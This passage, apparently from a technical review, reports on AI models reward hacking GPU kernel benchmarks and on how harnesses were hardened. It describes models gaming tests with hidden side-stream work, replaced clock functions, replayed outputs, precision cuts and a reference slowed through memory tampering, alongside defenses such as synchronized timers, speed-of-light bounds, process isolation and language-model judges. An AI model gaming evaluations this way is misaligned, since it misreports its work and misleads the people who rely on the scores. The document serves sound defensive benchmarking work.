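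Rules that scan a program's text catch only the cheats that someone has anticipated. *TritonRL* (Woo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined models that write in Triton, a Python-based language for GPU kernels. Some candidates passed a syntax check by including a dummy kernel that only copied data, while PyTorch did the matrix multiplication. Others hard-coded constants. The researchers added a check that the program calls its kernels and doesn't rely on PyTorch modules, and they used a language model to judge whether the code performs the task.

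This lowered the correctness of AutoTriton, an earlier model, from 87% to 57% on level 1 and from 94% to 1% on level 2. A task counted as solved if any of ten attempts succeeded. Woo and colleagues also found that AutoTriton and another specialized model produced more of these invalid kernels than the general models they were built from, apparently because training without a strict check had taught them the shortcut.

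*KernelGenBench* (2026) uses a more direct test. It runs a candidate normally, then runs it again with its Triton kernel replaced by one that does nothing. If the output is identical, the kernel contributed nothing to it. This test needs no list of forbidden words, but it wouldn't catch a candidate whose kernel does the easy part of the work while PyTorch does the rest.

### Better tasks and more varied inputs

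For robust-kbench, Sakana wrote new tasks instead of repairing the old ones. They cover nine operations from practical networks such as a small classifier of handwritten digits, the image network ResNet-18, and the language model Llama. A candidate kernel has to be correct across several input sizes, weight initialization methods, and random seeds. The sample configuration for one task, a linear layer, tests 64 inputs of 128 numbers each, then 4 inputs of 4,096 numbers each, with a different initialization method each time. The biases start at random values other than zero, so a kernel that leaves out the bias fails.

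The tolerance is also much tighter, at 0.00001 for both the absolute and relative parts. In the earlier example of two lists, an output could differ from a correct answer of 2 by at most 0.00003, so a constant would almost always fail.

Four of the nine operations also have a test of the backward pass, the part of training that calculates how a small change in each input and weight would affect the network's error. KernelBench tested only the forward pass, which produces the network's output. A backward kernel for a linear layer has to return separate results for the inputs, weights and biases, each of which depends on the data. The gains were smaller for backward kernels. The best reached a 1.20x speedup on an H100 GPU, and one was slightly slower than PyTorch.

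Still, a kernel can pass varied correctness tests without being meaningfully faster. Sakana timed each kernel on a single configuration, and for two simple operations the speedup shrank at input sizes the search hadn't used. The choice of baseline also remained a problem. The new kernel for LayerNorm, a normalization step, was 12.5 times as fast as ordinary PyTorch but more than five times slower than the code PyTorch's compiler generates.

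The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab repaired the existing benchmark in KernelBench v0.1. Its rule was to replace a task only if it could not be repaired. It kept some redundant operations that METR had flagged, where they reflected normal use or revealed interesting edge cases. At level 1, it fixed loss functions and removed multiplications that had pushed outputs close to zero. It replaced two tasks, a product over many numbers and a loss based on cosine similarity.

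Level 2 needed more work because many of its chains of operations canceled out. Some, such as task 13, applied softmax after an average had left only one value. Others enlarged their data and then shrank it again, or normalized it twice, so the second pass had no effect. The lab reordered these steps and restored missing layers. At level 3, all recurrent networks now take their hidden state as an input and return it as an output.

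The lab also enlarged many tasks. A relu that had taken 0.013 milliseconds now takes about 7, so the fixed cost of launching a kernel no longer dominates the measurement. After the repairs, every task was supposed to have outputs that vary with the input. Some tasks with constant outputs apparently remained, since *KernelBench-Verified* still found the three all-zero tasks in July 2026.

The new version also has a function, rand_mix, that draws test inputs from several distributions. These include the normal distribution, a uniform distribution between −1 and 1, two distributions that produce only positive numbers, and the Laplace distribution, which produces extreme values more often than the normal distribution does. The tasks still use the normal distribution by default.

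### How much random testing can find

If a kernel gives a wrong answer on a fraction p of random inputs, the probability that it passes n independent tests is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

A fault on 1% of inputs therefore escapes five tests with probability 0.99⁵, or about 95%. It escapes 1,000 tests with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. The same formula gives the chance of escape for other faults:

| Number of tests | Fault on 10% of inputs | Fault on 1% of inputs | Fault on 0.1% of inputs | Fault only on an untested shape |
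|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 95% | 99.5% | 100% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 37% | 90% | 100% |
| 1,000 | practically 0 | 0.004% | 37% | 100% |

Five passes are weak evidence that a kernel is correct. A kernel that fails on 45% of inputs has about a 5% chance of passing all five tests. A kernel that fails on about 3% of inputs has the same chance of passing 100 tests, and one that fails on about 0.3% has the same chance of passing 1,000. Li and colleagues considered five inputs insufficient and used 1,000. Using 1,000 inputs would have made little difference to the 100 kernels that Ouyang and colleagues tested, since each of those either always passed or always failed. The extra inputs also made no difference to the 120x kernel for task 83, because the correct output was zero for all 1,000.

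Each test input is a whole set of tensors, so random testing is stronger than it may look. For example, a kernel might mishandle any number above 4. Only about 3 in 100,000 numbers from a standard normal distribution are that large, but a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix contains nearly 17 million numbers, so about 530 of them will exceed 4. The first test should catch the fault unless later steps hide it.

If the kernel fails only on inputs above 6, five tests miss the fault 92% of the time, since a number that large turns up in only about one matrix in 60. Switching to the Laplace distribution helps far more than adding a few tests, because a matrix of the same size would then contain about 20,000 numbers above 6. This is the sort of fault that rand_mix can expose.

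Running more tests can't expose a fault that depends on something the harness never varies. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* lists tensor shapes, hardware and memory layouts among the gaps in KernelBench. Memory layout matters because PyTorch can transpose a matrix by changing the order in which it reads the numbers, without moving them in memory. A kernel that assumes the usual order will then read the wrong entries, but tests that only change the matrix's values won't reveal this.

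That study estimated how much this mattered by examining three generated kernels for each level 1 task. The language model o3-mini was asked to look for flaws and write a test for each one, and the researchers then checked the tests by hand. They concluded that KernelBench overestimated the correctness rate by 31%. One kernel that had passed lacked a safeguard to keep its threads from interfering with each other, which is a bug by any standard. Whether a failure on a new shape counts as a bug is more debatable, since KernelBench is deliberately designed for kernels that work at one size. The 31% may therefore include some kernels that did what the task required.

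## False speedups from faulty timing, 2025

A candidate kernel can do all the work, return the right answer, and still get a false speedup if the timer stops too early. In 2025 this happened because KernelBench's timer measured only the main CUDA stream and missed any work the candidate ran on another stream.

### Work in a side stream

The timing code, which Li and colleagues reprint, queues one CUDA event before the call to the candidate and one after it, and makes the CPU wait for the whole GPU only in its last line. Suppose that PyTorch needs 0.36 ms for a task, and that a candidate does the same work at the same speed but in a stream of its own:

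1. The GPU reaches the start event and records the time as 0.
2. The candidate opens a side stream, queues the computation there, and returns its output tensor at once. The memory for the tensor exists, but the GPU hasn't filled it yet.
3. The harness queues the end event in the main stream. Nothing is ahead of it, so the GPU records the time immediately, at 0.02 ms.
4. The GPU finishes the computation in the side stream at about 0.36 ms.
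5. The CPU stops waiting, subtracts the two recorded times, and gets 0.02 ms.

The speedup comes out as 0.36 / 0.02 = 18, although the candidate is no faster than PyTorch. The harness waits for the whole GPU one line too late, after the GPU has recorded the end time, so the wait only ensures that the output is complete. More inputs, a stricter tolerance or a different order of runs can't expose the candidate, because its output is correct.

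The 0.02 ms is roughly the time the CPU takes to queue the work, which doesn't necessarily increase when the work takes longer. If the task took 3.6 ms, the same trick would show a false speedup of 180x.

Not every extra stream has this effect. CUDA's default stream traditionally waits for work in ordinary streams, so the end event would wait for that work too. But *CUDA Streams and Events* explains that PyTorch creates its extra streams with a "non-blocking" flag that exempts them from this rule. If a candidate requests a stream from PyTorch in the usual way, the end event therefore won't wait for the work in that stream. KernelBench's developers later tested their harness with a deliberately cheating kernel that used a non-blocking stream, according to the commit notes in *Benchmarking guide* (PaliC, 2025), a draft for the benchmark's users.

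Streams also have legitimate uses, such as running two independent operations at the same time, but programmers had long known that they can make timing unreliable. In *Concurrent kernel timing with cudaEvents*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, one poster relays a warning that events in the wrong stream may time unintended operations. In February 2025, METR excluded 17 solutions that used streams because it could not measure them unless they synchronized their own streams. METR did not label these solutions as cheating, and some may have been good kernels.

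### CUDA-L1

Five months later the loophole appeared on a much larger scale in CUDA-L1, a model that Li and colleagues trained by rewarding it for speed. They found that 82 of its 250 implementations (32.8%) used side streams to appear faster than they were. This led to an overall speedup of 18x, which they call entirely artificial. If the other 168 averaged about 3x, the 82 must have averaged almost 50x.

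The current paper presents this as a problem from the initial training. But the original abstract, still shown on the Hugging Face page for Li and colleagues' paper, reported an average speedup of 17.7x and a peak of 449x as the main result. That average is so close to the one from the faulty timer that it very probably came from the same timer. In the comments on that page, a user who had tested some of the kernels with others complained that the timings did not properly synchronize streams other than the default. The team replied that it had fixed the synchronization and updated its repository.

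The corrected mean is 3.12x and the median 1.42x. A table of results by GPU in the current paper seems to be left over from the earlier version, since its figures for the A100 average out at 17.6x and peak at the same 449x. This makes it possible to compare the results level by level:

| KernelBench level | Tasks | Earlier mean | Corrected mean | Earlier median | Corrected median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
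| 1 | 100 | 12.3x | 2.78x | 1.65x | 1.28x |
| 2 | 100 | 6.39x | 3.55x | 1.61x | 1.39x |
| 3 | 50 | 50.8x | 2.96x | 2.66x | 1.94x |

The medians fell modestly, while the level 3 mean fell sharply. This fits the side-stream exploit, because level 3 consists of whole networks, which tend to have more work to hide. Timing may not explain the whole fall, though. The user on Hugging Face also objected to weak baselines, caches that stayed warm between runs, and candidates that switched on PyTorch features that the reference could also have used. After correcting for all this on five randomly chosen tasks, the user found speedups below 1.5x.

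Even the corrected mean speedups are sensitive to outliers. The current abstract gives 2.39x for the same kernels on an H100, but a table in the paper gives 3.85x. The table includes one kernel at 368x, and the other 249 average 2.39x, so that single measurement seems to account for the difference.

### The fix and the other defenses

Li and colleagues fixed the timer by making the main stream wait for each of the candidate's streams before the harness records the end event. In the example, the GPU would then reach the end event at about 0.36 ms, and the speedup would be 1. They concluded that prompt instructions alone could not solve the problem.

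The repaired code goes through a list of the candidate's streams, so it works only if the list is complete. However, a candidate's compiled CUDA code can open a stream without registering it in Python. Making the CPU wait for the whole device before queuing the end event is safer because it requires no list. NVIDIA documents how to wait for a single stream and for the whole device.

The training prompt came to forbid the model's two other tricks, shrinking task parameters and returning stored results. Li and colleagues also added three defenses to the training itself:

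- When a reward jumped, another language model, DeepSeek-R1, read the code and judged whether it was cheating. It identified over 60% of the cases.
- A database of known cheats supplied the three most similar ones as context for that judgment. The team's project page puts its size at more than 500 patterns and says that it improved detection accuracy by 25%.
- The training procedure capped unusually high rewards, so that no single result, false or genuine, could dominate.

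At a detection rate of 60%, about 33 of the 82 stream exploits would have escaped the first of these. The cap is also looser than its value of 1.5 suggests. Li and colleagues chose that value on the grounds that a 1.5x speedup is already significant, but their formula first subtracts the average reward and divides by the standard deviation, so the cap lies 1.5 standard deviations above the average. With an average speedup of 2x and a standard deviation of 4, the cap would be 8x.

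Their measurements were otherwise unusually careful. Each candidate had a GPU to itself for 30 minutes, enough for at least tens of thousands of runs. The reference and the candidate ran in random order within each round. The harness divided the measurements into seven groups, discarded the evaluation if the groups disagreed too much, and otherwise took the median of the group averages. If a speedup exceeded 3x or doubled the previous record, a second GPU of the same type had to reproduce it to within 10%.

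None of this protects against an exploit that runs work on a side stream. Repetition reduces random error, but the exploit stops the timer early by about the same amount every time. A second GPU running the same timing code will show the same false speedup.

### Choosing a clock

CUDA events are one of the three main ways PyTorch users time a kernel. They are precise because the GPU itself records the times. MLC's *Measuring and Analyzing GPU Kernel Performance* describes them as measuring the time that elapses in a GPU stream, a limitation that CUDA-L1 exploited.

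Triton's do_bench function uses the same events but measures more carefully. It warms up the kernel, chooses the number of runs to fill a fixed time budget, and clears the GPU's cache before each run. METR used it instead of KernelBench's own timer to get more reliable measurements. But do_bench also places its events in a single stream, and METR still had to exclude the 17 solutions.

A synchronized wall-clock timer reads the CPU's clock, calls the candidate, waits for all GPU work to finish, and reads the clock again. MLC describes the result as the time from the start of the call until all the GPU work it requires is complete. This includes work on side streams and the time Python and the CPU take to queue the work. The queueing time makes the method less precise for very short kernels.

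| Method | What ends the measurement | Does it clear the GPU's cache? | Time recorded in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA events as in KernelBench | The GPU reaches the end event in the main stream | Only if the harness adds this | 0.02 ms |
| Triton's do_bench | The GPU reaches the end event in the current stream | Yes, before each run | about 0.02 ms |
| Synchronized wall clock | The whole GPU has finished | Only if the harness adds this | slightly over 0.36 ms |

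A harness could use two of these timing methods together with little extra work. If event timing gives 0.02 ms and the wall clock gives 0.37 ms, the gap is too large to be ordinary overhead, and someone should read the code.

A candidate can still tamper with any of these clocks if it runs in the same process. A timer in a separate process is more independent. It uses its own clock to record when it sends the inputs and when it receives the finished output. Transferring the data takes extra time, but the candidate can't change the clock.

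### Conditions for a fair measurement

Faulty timing can make even a kernel that doesn't exploit the benchmark look several times faster or slower than it is. The first run is often very slow because the GPU has to load code and set itself up. In an example from Jan's *How we (try to) benchmark GPU kernels accurately*, the first run took 2,775.5 microseconds and later ones took 22.4. Including that first run in an average of 100 runs would more than double the result, to about 50 microseconds. Benchmark harnesses therefore discard a few warm-up runs.

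Warm-up also leaves data in the L2 cache, a fast memory between the GPU's processors and its main memory. A kernel can then read its inputs from the cache on every run but the first, which it might not be able to do inside a real network. An A100 has 40 MB of L2 cache, according to PaliC, whose draft recommends flushing the cache before every timed run. The harness can do this by overwriting a large block of unrelated memory before it starts the clock. Timing with a cold cache may understate a kernel's speed in some cases, since one layer often reads what the previous layer has just written, but both versions are at least timed under the same conditions.

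Processors also change their clock frequency with temperature, power use and load. Speechmatics, a speech recognition company, includes fixing the clocks in its guide to timing PyTorch code. If a harness can't fix the clocks, it can alternate the reference and the candidate in random order, as Li and colleagues did, so that slow drift affects both about equally. PaliC also recommends the median over the mean, because a few interrupted runs can distort the mean.

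The remaining conditions matter mainly for candidates that cheat. The inputs should change between the timed runs as well as between the correctness tests. If all 100 timed runs use the same matrices, a candidate can compute the product once during warm-up and return the stored copy each time. Each copy is correct, so comparing the output won't reveal this. The new values should sometimes go into the same memory as the old ones, to catch a candidate that reuses results based on the input's memory address.

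The harness also has to check the output of the runs it times. The user on Hugging Face reported CUDA-L1 kernels that passed the correctness tests using results stored during warm-up and then produced wrong results. Code can also behave differently on later calls for legitimate reasons. On its first call, CUDA-L1's implementation of an LSTM, an older type of network for sequences, computes the answer normally and records the GPU operations as a CUDA graph, a fixed sequence that the CPU can start with a single command. Later calls with inputs of the same shape replay the graph, so a test of only the first call would check code that the timer never measures.

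Wafer's defenses had a similar gap. The check for side streams compared timings but discarded the outputs, and a faulty kernel passed it.

Checking the timed output also catches delayed work that synchronization misses. Synchronization waits only for work already queued on the GPU. A candidate could start a background CPU thread that queues the computation a moment later, or return an object that computes nothing until it is read. If the harness copies the output into its own memory before stopping the clock, the candidate has to finish the work within the measured time or return wrong numbers. Copying adds time, so the harness should also include it when timing the reference.

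### Tasks that were too short

Launching a kernel takes a few microseconds regardless of how much the kernel does. NVIDIA's *Best practices when benchmarking CUDA applications* gives an average of 2.70 microseconds for an empty kernel on one of its servers, with a standard deviation of 16%. Python and PyTorch add more overhead. The total is negligible for a kernel that runs for several milliseconds, but the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab found that dozens of KernelBench's level 1 and 2 tasks ran in microseconds on an H100. The lab credits Tri Dao, who created FlashAttention, with pointing this out.

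The original relu task took 13 microseconds. Suppose 10 of those were overhead and 3 were the kernel's work. A new kernel that is twice as fast would cut the total to 11.5 microseconds, a speedup of only 1.13x. A candidate that leaves the kernel alone and cuts the overhead to 1 microsecond would reach 3.25x. The saving is real for anyone who runs operations this small, but it is a poor measure of the kernel's quality.

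CUDA-L1's 3.4x speedup on an LSTM depended on a CUDA graph, which replaces many separate kernel launches with one. Without the graph, no combination of the other optimizations helped. When Li and colleagues gave the KernelBench references CUDA graphs too, the median speedup across the benchmark fell from 1.42x to 1.20x, and CUDA-L1 was faster on 147 of the 229 tasks compared.

In KernelBench v0.1, the Stanford lab changed the sizes of level 1 and 2 tasks, aiming for runtimes of 1 to 15 milliseconds on an H100. Multiplying two square matrices went from 0.347 to 3.81 ms, a batch of matrix multiplications from 0.104 to 8.47 ms, and a sum from 0.0148 to 5.41 ms. The lab also shrank tasks that took longer than 15 ms, to keep the benchmark practical. With 10 microseconds of overhead, a kernel that halves 7 ms of work now gets a speedup of almost exactly 2.

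Other developers keep short tasks and change the measurement instead. FlashInfer, a library of kernels for language models, recommends its simplest event timer only where launch overhead is negligible. AMD's *Performance measurement methodology in AgentKernelArena* describes putting enough copies of a kernel into one CUDA graph to fill about a millisecond, then dividing the total time by the number of copies. This removes nearly all the launch overhead, but repeating a kernel back to back keeps its data in the cache.

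Longer tasks have another advantage that the Stanford lab doesn't mention. A harness can wait for the whole GPU to finish before recording the end time, because a few extra microseconds no longer matter. Longer tasks also make the side-stream exploit easier to spot, since a candidate that hides 7 ms of work and records 0.02 ms gets a speedup of 350x.

### The speed-of-light bound

How fast is too fast? A speedup alone can't answer that, because the reference may be slow. The Stanford lab therefore recommends comparing a kernel's running time with the shortest time in which the hardware could do the work, known as the speed-of-light bound:

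minimum time = max(arithmetic operations / peak arithmetic rate, bytes moved / peak memory bandwidth)

The formula takes the larger of the two times because a GPU can calculate and move data at once. The lab's example multiplies two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices on an H100 in BF16, a 16-bit number format. Each number in the output requires 4,096 multiplications and about as many additions, and there are 4,096² outputs. This makes 2 × 4,096³, or about 137 billion operations. The H100 can do at most about 990 trillion of these per second, so the arithmetic takes at least

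137 × 10⁹ / 990 × 10¹² seconds ≈ 0.138 ms.

The kernel has to read two matrices and write one, which is about 100 million bytes at 2 bytes per number. The H100's main memory can move 3.35 trillion bytes per second, so the transfers take at least 0.03 ms. The bound is the larger of the two times, 0.138 ms.

A recorded time of 0.02 ms for this multiplication would therefore be impossible, and a harness could reject it without any stream-specific checks. The bound assumes that every arithmetic unit is always busy and that launching the kernel takes no time, so real kernels are slower. The lab suggests a closer look even at a kernel that comes near the bound.

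But a cheating kernel can easily record a time above the bound. If PyTorch takes 0.36 ms, a candidate could do part of the multiplication in the main stream and the rest in a side stream, record 0.15 ms, and get a false speedup of 2.4x. The largest false speedup that can go undetected is the reference's time divided by the bound, so a slow reference allows larger false speedups than a well-tuned one. The false speedups that go undetected are also believable, because good kernels often achieve speedups of that size.

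KernelBench's developers have added a cruder check that times the PyTorch reference and flags excessive speedups over it. This check doesn't require counting operations, but it can also miss small false speedups, and it will flag a genuine improvement over a very slow reference.

The bound can also wrongly flag kernels whose speedups are real, because it assumes a particular amount of arithmetic. The row-scaling shortcut for diagonal matrices only needs to read one full matrix and write another. At this size, that takes about 0.02 ms, a seventh of the bound for the full multiplication. Even for ordinary matrices, Strassen's algorithm needs fewer multiplications than the usual method. A kernel that silently converts its inputs to BF16 can also beat the 32-bit bound while doing every multiplication, because an H100 has a much higher peak rate in BF16 than in 32-bit arithmetic.

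The memory part of the bound is harder to beat legitimately, because a kernel that multiplies two arbitrary matrices has to read both and write the result, whatever algorithm it uses. That takes at least 0.03 ms. The main exception is a warm cache. An H100's 50 MB L2 cache could hold about half of these three matrices from the previous run, and the kernel would then need fewer transfers from main memory than the formula assumes. If the harness flushes the cache before each run, a time below the memory limit is strong evidence of a fault, whereas a time below only the arithmetic limit is a reason to read the code.

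## Harnesses built to withstand cheating, 2026

Most of the repairs of 2025 came after someone had published a false speedup, but in 2026 developers began to plan for cheating before they published results. *CANN Bench* (2026), which tests AI-written kernels for Huawei's Ascend processors, includes its defenses in the specification instead of relying on a later review of the leaderboard. NVIDIA also counted the cheats its defenses caught.

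### SOL-ExecBench

In March 2026, NVIDIA released SOL-ExecBench, a benchmark of 235 kernel tasks for its B200 GPU. Lin, Modi and colleagues (*SOL-ExecBench*, 2026) took the tasks from 124 existing AI models and gave most tasks about 16 input sizes, where KernelBench has one. Before the release, they ran an AI optimizer on every candidate task and dropped those whose definitions let the optimizer get a high speedup without writing a faster kernel. Outside users had found many such tasks in KernelBench after its release.

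The optimizer starts several agents on each task. They submit kernels to the harness, and the agents in the next round can build on any kernel that passed. Like Sakana's archive, this arrangement can spread a cheat that slips through. Of about 4,060 submissions, the harness and a language model acting as judge rejected 589, or 14.5%. Four exploits account for nearly all of them:

| Exploit | Submissions | Main defense |
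|---|---|---|
| Computing in lower precision and converting the result back | 259 | Tighter tolerances |
| Replacing the functions that read the clock | 134 | Comparing the functions' memory addresses before and after the run |
| Hiding work in other CUDA streams | 100 | A ban on extra streams |
| Replaying a stored output | 67 | New memory addresses for the inputs, and the judge |

Assuming no submission was counted twice, the other 29 used rarer tricks, such as running the work on a background CPU thread, which the harness detects by counting threads.

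In the largest group, a candidate receives 32-bit numbers, does the arithmetic in 16 bits, and converts the answer back to 32. Lin and colleagues set each task's tolerance by running the reference repeatedly on random inputs and adding a 25% margin to the absolute tolerance those runs required. They accept lower precision if the output stays within that tolerance, so the count of 259 depends on that criterion.

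In the second group, a candidate might replace Event.elapsed_time, which returns the time between two CUDA events, with a function that returns a tiny number. The harness checks whether the function's memory address has changed. A candidate that restored the original function before this check could probably still avoid detection.

The ban on extra streams rules out some good kernels. Lin and colleagues accept this, arguing that large language-model kernels gain little from running several streams at once.

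The harness copies the inputs before each timed run and shifts them by 256 bytes in memory, so that a candidate can't use an input's address to recognize it and replay a stored output. A candidate could still recognize an input by its values, and Lin and colleagues rely on the judge to catch that.

One kernel, written in NVIDIA's CuTe language, passed the correctness check but did no work during the timed runs. The candidate code used a CUDA graph, which PyTorch records on a separate stream, but it didn't pass that stream to the kernel. The kernel therefore ran once, during the recording, and filled the output buffer with the right answer. The recorded graph was empty, so every timed replay finished almost instantly. Lin and colleagues call this a sophisticated exploit, though forgetting to pass a stream is also an ordinary programming mistake. Clearing the output buffer before a timed run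 and checking it afterwards would catch the problem whether or not it was deliberate.

### A score measured against the hardware

SOL-ExecBench doesn't rank kernels by speedup. Its score compares a kernel with both a baseline and the speed-of-light bound:

S = (T_b − T_SOL) / ((T_k − T_SOL) + (T_b − T_SOL))

Here T_k is the candidate's time, T_b the baseline's time, and T_SOL the bound. Suppose the baseline takes 100 microseconds and the bound is 50. A candidate that also takes 100 scores 0.5, one that takes 75 scores 0.67, and one that reaches 50 scores 1. An incorrect candidate scores 0.

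The score limits how much a false result can raise the average. Cheating on one of the 235 tasks adds at most 0.5 / 235, or about 0.002, compared with submitting a kernel that matches the baseline. If the benchmark averaged speedups instead, a false 100x speedup on one task would raise the average by about 0.4.

If a candidate beats the bound, Lin and colleagues treat it as a reason to inspect both the kernel and the bound. The software that calculates the bounds uses only the shapes of the inputs, so a kernel that exploits a pattern in the values could legitimately beat the bound. A false time just above the bound is still not flagged. In the example, a false time of 55 microseconds would score 0.91.

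The optimizer's kernels had a median score of 0.732 with the PyTorch reference as the baseline, which corresponds to closing about 63% of the gap between PyTorch and the bound. Lin and colleagues plan to use the best of these kernels as the baselines for later submissions. If one of them were an undetected cheat, honest kernels would have to compete with a false time, so they require a person to review each kernel before it becomes a baseline.

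### Keeping the candidate away from the grader

Many of these exploits are possible only because the candidate shares a process with the code that grades it. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) report an extreme example in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*. A language model told to attack the harness on a KernelBench pooling task got a speedup of 93,862x by slowing the reference instead of improving the candidate. It used Python's memory manager to find the reference among the objects in the process, then changed it to perform useless matrix multiplications before each timed call.

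If the candidate runs in its own process, it can't find the reference this way. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) lists another problem with sharing a process: some candidates change PyTorch's numerical precision settings. Those settings apply to the whole process, so they could affect the reference too.

SOL-ExecBench runs each candidate kernel in its own process, mainly to keep one candidate from affecting the next. It prepares the reference outputs elsewhere, then sends them to the candidate's process for comparison. The timer apparently runs in that process too, since the harness checks whether the candidate has replaced it. A stricter design would keep the timing and comparison out of the candidate's process.

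Agents that can edit files create another risk. KernelBench-Hard, a benchmark by the engineer Elliot Arledge, keeps each task's reference, correctness test, timing code and a file that includes the tolerance in one folder. To test a kernel locally, a user puts it in the same folder. An agent with permission to write there could raise the tolerance, unless the harness restored the original files before grading.

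*GPUPhysBench* (2026), a benchmark for physics simulations on GPUs, guards against cheating. The agent works in a container under a user account that can't open the references or the grading code, and the harness confirms this before the agent starts. For scoring, the harness restores the parts of the program that the agent wasn't supposed to change. It then recompiles everything in a clean folder with its own copy of the grader and ignores anything the agent compiled.

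Isolation protects the grader, but it doesn't show whether the kernel does the work. A candidate that returns zeros for a task whose answer is always zero will pass in any container. Even in a separate process, a candidate can avoid being timed by running its work on a side stream if the timer measures only the main stream. CANN Bench therefore combines separate processes with hidden test cases, and gives credit for speed only if the harness detects the submitted kernel running on the processor.

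### Checking the source code by rule

A harness can also scan a candidate's source code for known tricks before running it. KernelBench added such a checker in January 2026. According to KernelBench's user notes, *Evaluation*, the checker compares the code with a set of text patterns, and the developers call it experimental and unfinished.

These patterns are as crude as the text rules that Baronio and colleagues used. A simple rule against torch.matmul misses a candidate that builds the name from two pieces at runtime, and can reject one that only mentions torch.matmul in a comment.

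The harness in *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* checks each candidate with Python's own parser, which breaks a program into its grammatical parts and so can distinguish a comment from a function call. It rejects a candidate that contains no CUDA kernel, leaves all the operations to existing libraries, or replaces timing or grading code. A rejected candidate cannot count as the best attempt on its task. The harness also gives the agent instructions against cheating, but its developers don't count those as enforcement.

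Even a full Python parser can't show what a candidate's CUDA kernel computes, because the CUDA code is stored as a string in the Python file. Some submissions to SOL-ExecBench had no kernel source to read because the agent had already compiled the kernel to machine code and encoded that as text.

Rules are also poor at catching accidental errors. Sakana's faulty triangular kernel from 2025 would pass all the rules above, because its code defines and calls a real kernel and does not change the harness.

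### Dr. Kernel's training environment

Source code can also contain a kernel that never runs. *DR. KERNEL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows a candidate that defined a Triton kernel for a normalization step but never called it. The candidate also skipped the real computation whenever PyTorch's training mode was on, which is the default.

Liu and colleagues were training language models to write kernels, so their environment, KernelGym, had to catch such cases automatically. It intercepts the function that Triton uses to launch kernels and records which ones run. It tests each candidate with training mode on and off, and marks it incorrect if no Triton kernel runs in either mode. Each test runs in a new process with the GPU to itself, which also keeps a crash from stopping the training.

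Without the check, the share of kernels that were correct and faster than PyTorch stopped rising after about 50 training steps. With it, the share of cheating candidates on KernelBench level 2 fell from about 20% to 3% as Liu and colleagues trained their larger model. On level 1, the final share was 1.7%, compared with about 10% for AutoTriton. These figures include only the cheating that the researchers could detect.

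KernelGym also counts speedups only up to 3x, so a false 100x earns no more than a real 3x. But, like Kevin, the models could still earn a reward by writing a kernel for a trivial part of the task and leaving the rest to PyTorch. In one example, the new kernel accounted for 0.014% of the GPU's running time. Liu and colleagues called this lazy optimization and added a third term to the reward for a correct candidate:

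reward = 1 + speedup + share of GPU time spent in the new kernels

They also dropped training examples where that share was below 30% and kept all those where it was above 40%. Together, these changes substantially raised the number of kernels at least 1.2 times as fast as PyTorch.

The new term rewards time spent in a kernel, whether or not the kernel does anything useful. If a candidate does all the work in PyTorch, which takes 1 ms, and adds a useless Triton kernel that takes another 1 ms, its speedup is 0.5 and the kernel's share of the runtime is 0.5, so the reward is 2. If the useless kernel takes almost no time, the speedup is about 1 and the share is about 0, so the reward is again 2. A kernel that does all the work at PyTorch's speed gets 3. The reward therefore favors kernels that do the work, but it doesn't exclude useless ones. KernelGenBench's test, which swaps in a kernel that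 does nothing, would exclude them.

### Review by language models

A language model can read a whole candidate, including the CUDA code, and judge whether it does what the task asks. Several harnesses in 2026 used such a judge as a last step. In *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026), a check that needs less computation first confirms that the program can reach its new kernel. GPT-5 then looks for known kinds of cheating, and it can also label a candidate as cheating of an unknown kind. GPUPhysBench has Claude Opus 5 read the agent's logs as well as its code, because the code alone wouldn't show that an agent had used the internet. KernelBench-Verified uses two models as independent judges.

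In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Sakana measured how accurate this kind of review is for ordinary errors, using three reviewers with separate instructions. The reviewer for compilation errors was right 82% of the time, the one for memory errors 80%, and the one for wrong numbers 73%. Sakana tuned each on only 30 kernels, half of them correct, so guessing would have given 50%. With so few kernels, an accuracy of 80% could easily be 65% or 90% on a larger set.

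That is good enough for Sakana's purpose. Its system proposes eight kernels at a time and uses the reviewers to choose four for testing on a GPU, since compiling a kernel takes at least a minute. If a faulty kernel gets past the reviewers, the GPU test will usually reject it.

Detecting cheating is a harder task for a judge, because it must catch kernels that pass the other tests. Suppose a judge correctly classifies 80% of cheating kernels and 80% of legitimate ones, and that 145 of 1,000 submissions cheat, about the same share as in SOL-ExecBench. The judge catches 116 cheating kernels and misses 29, but it also flags 171 of the 855 legitimate ones, so about 60% of the flagged kernels are legitimate. The real figures for a strong model may be much better, but anyone running a harness that rejects kernels based only on a judge's verdict needs to know both error rates.

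KernelBench-Hard publishes some of its judge's failures. It scores kernels by how close they come to the GPU's peak performance. One task requires a matrix multiplication in an 8-bit format, but agents reached 80% to 90% of the peak by using a 16-bit format instead, and the judge caught only some of them. In another task, agents roughly doubled their speed by leaving out a step that protects against rounding errors, and the test inputs weren't extreme enough to expose the errors. Comparing the results with the hardware's limits doesn't reveal either shortcut, since all these speeds are physically possible.

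Arledge still does much of the auditing himself. In Manifund's *kernelbench an independent benchmark for ai automated gpu kernel engineering*, he requests $15,000 to run the benchmark for six months, including $5,000 for his own time, most of which he expects to spend on audits. No result appears on the leaderboard until it has passed an audit, and he has disqualified several impressive results. The audits also reveal differences between models that may not be visible in their scores. After comparing Moonshot's Kimi K2.7-Code with its predecessor and with Claude Fable 5, Arledge concluded that "K2.7 is more honest but not more capable", as quoted in The Executive Brief's *Kimi K2.7-Code claims 30% fewer thinking tokens, but independent checks raise doubts*.

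### KernelGuard

Nobody can audit every entry this way in a competition that receives thousands of submissions a day. *KernelBot* is an open platform where people and their AI agents compete to write the fastest kernel for a task. Its evaluation code is public, which makes the contest transparent but also helps cheaters. In the experiments of Zhong and colleagues, attackers twice found the trick of slowing the reference when they could read the harness's code, but never in 49 attempts without it.

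Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues, in *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard*, describe the defense they added to the platform. It has three layers:

1. Fixed rules, first written by experts, scan the source code.
2. A speed test rejects times that are physically impossible. The limits are deliberately conservative, to avoid rejecting good kernels.
3. A language model with access to tools looks for cheats that the first two layers missed.

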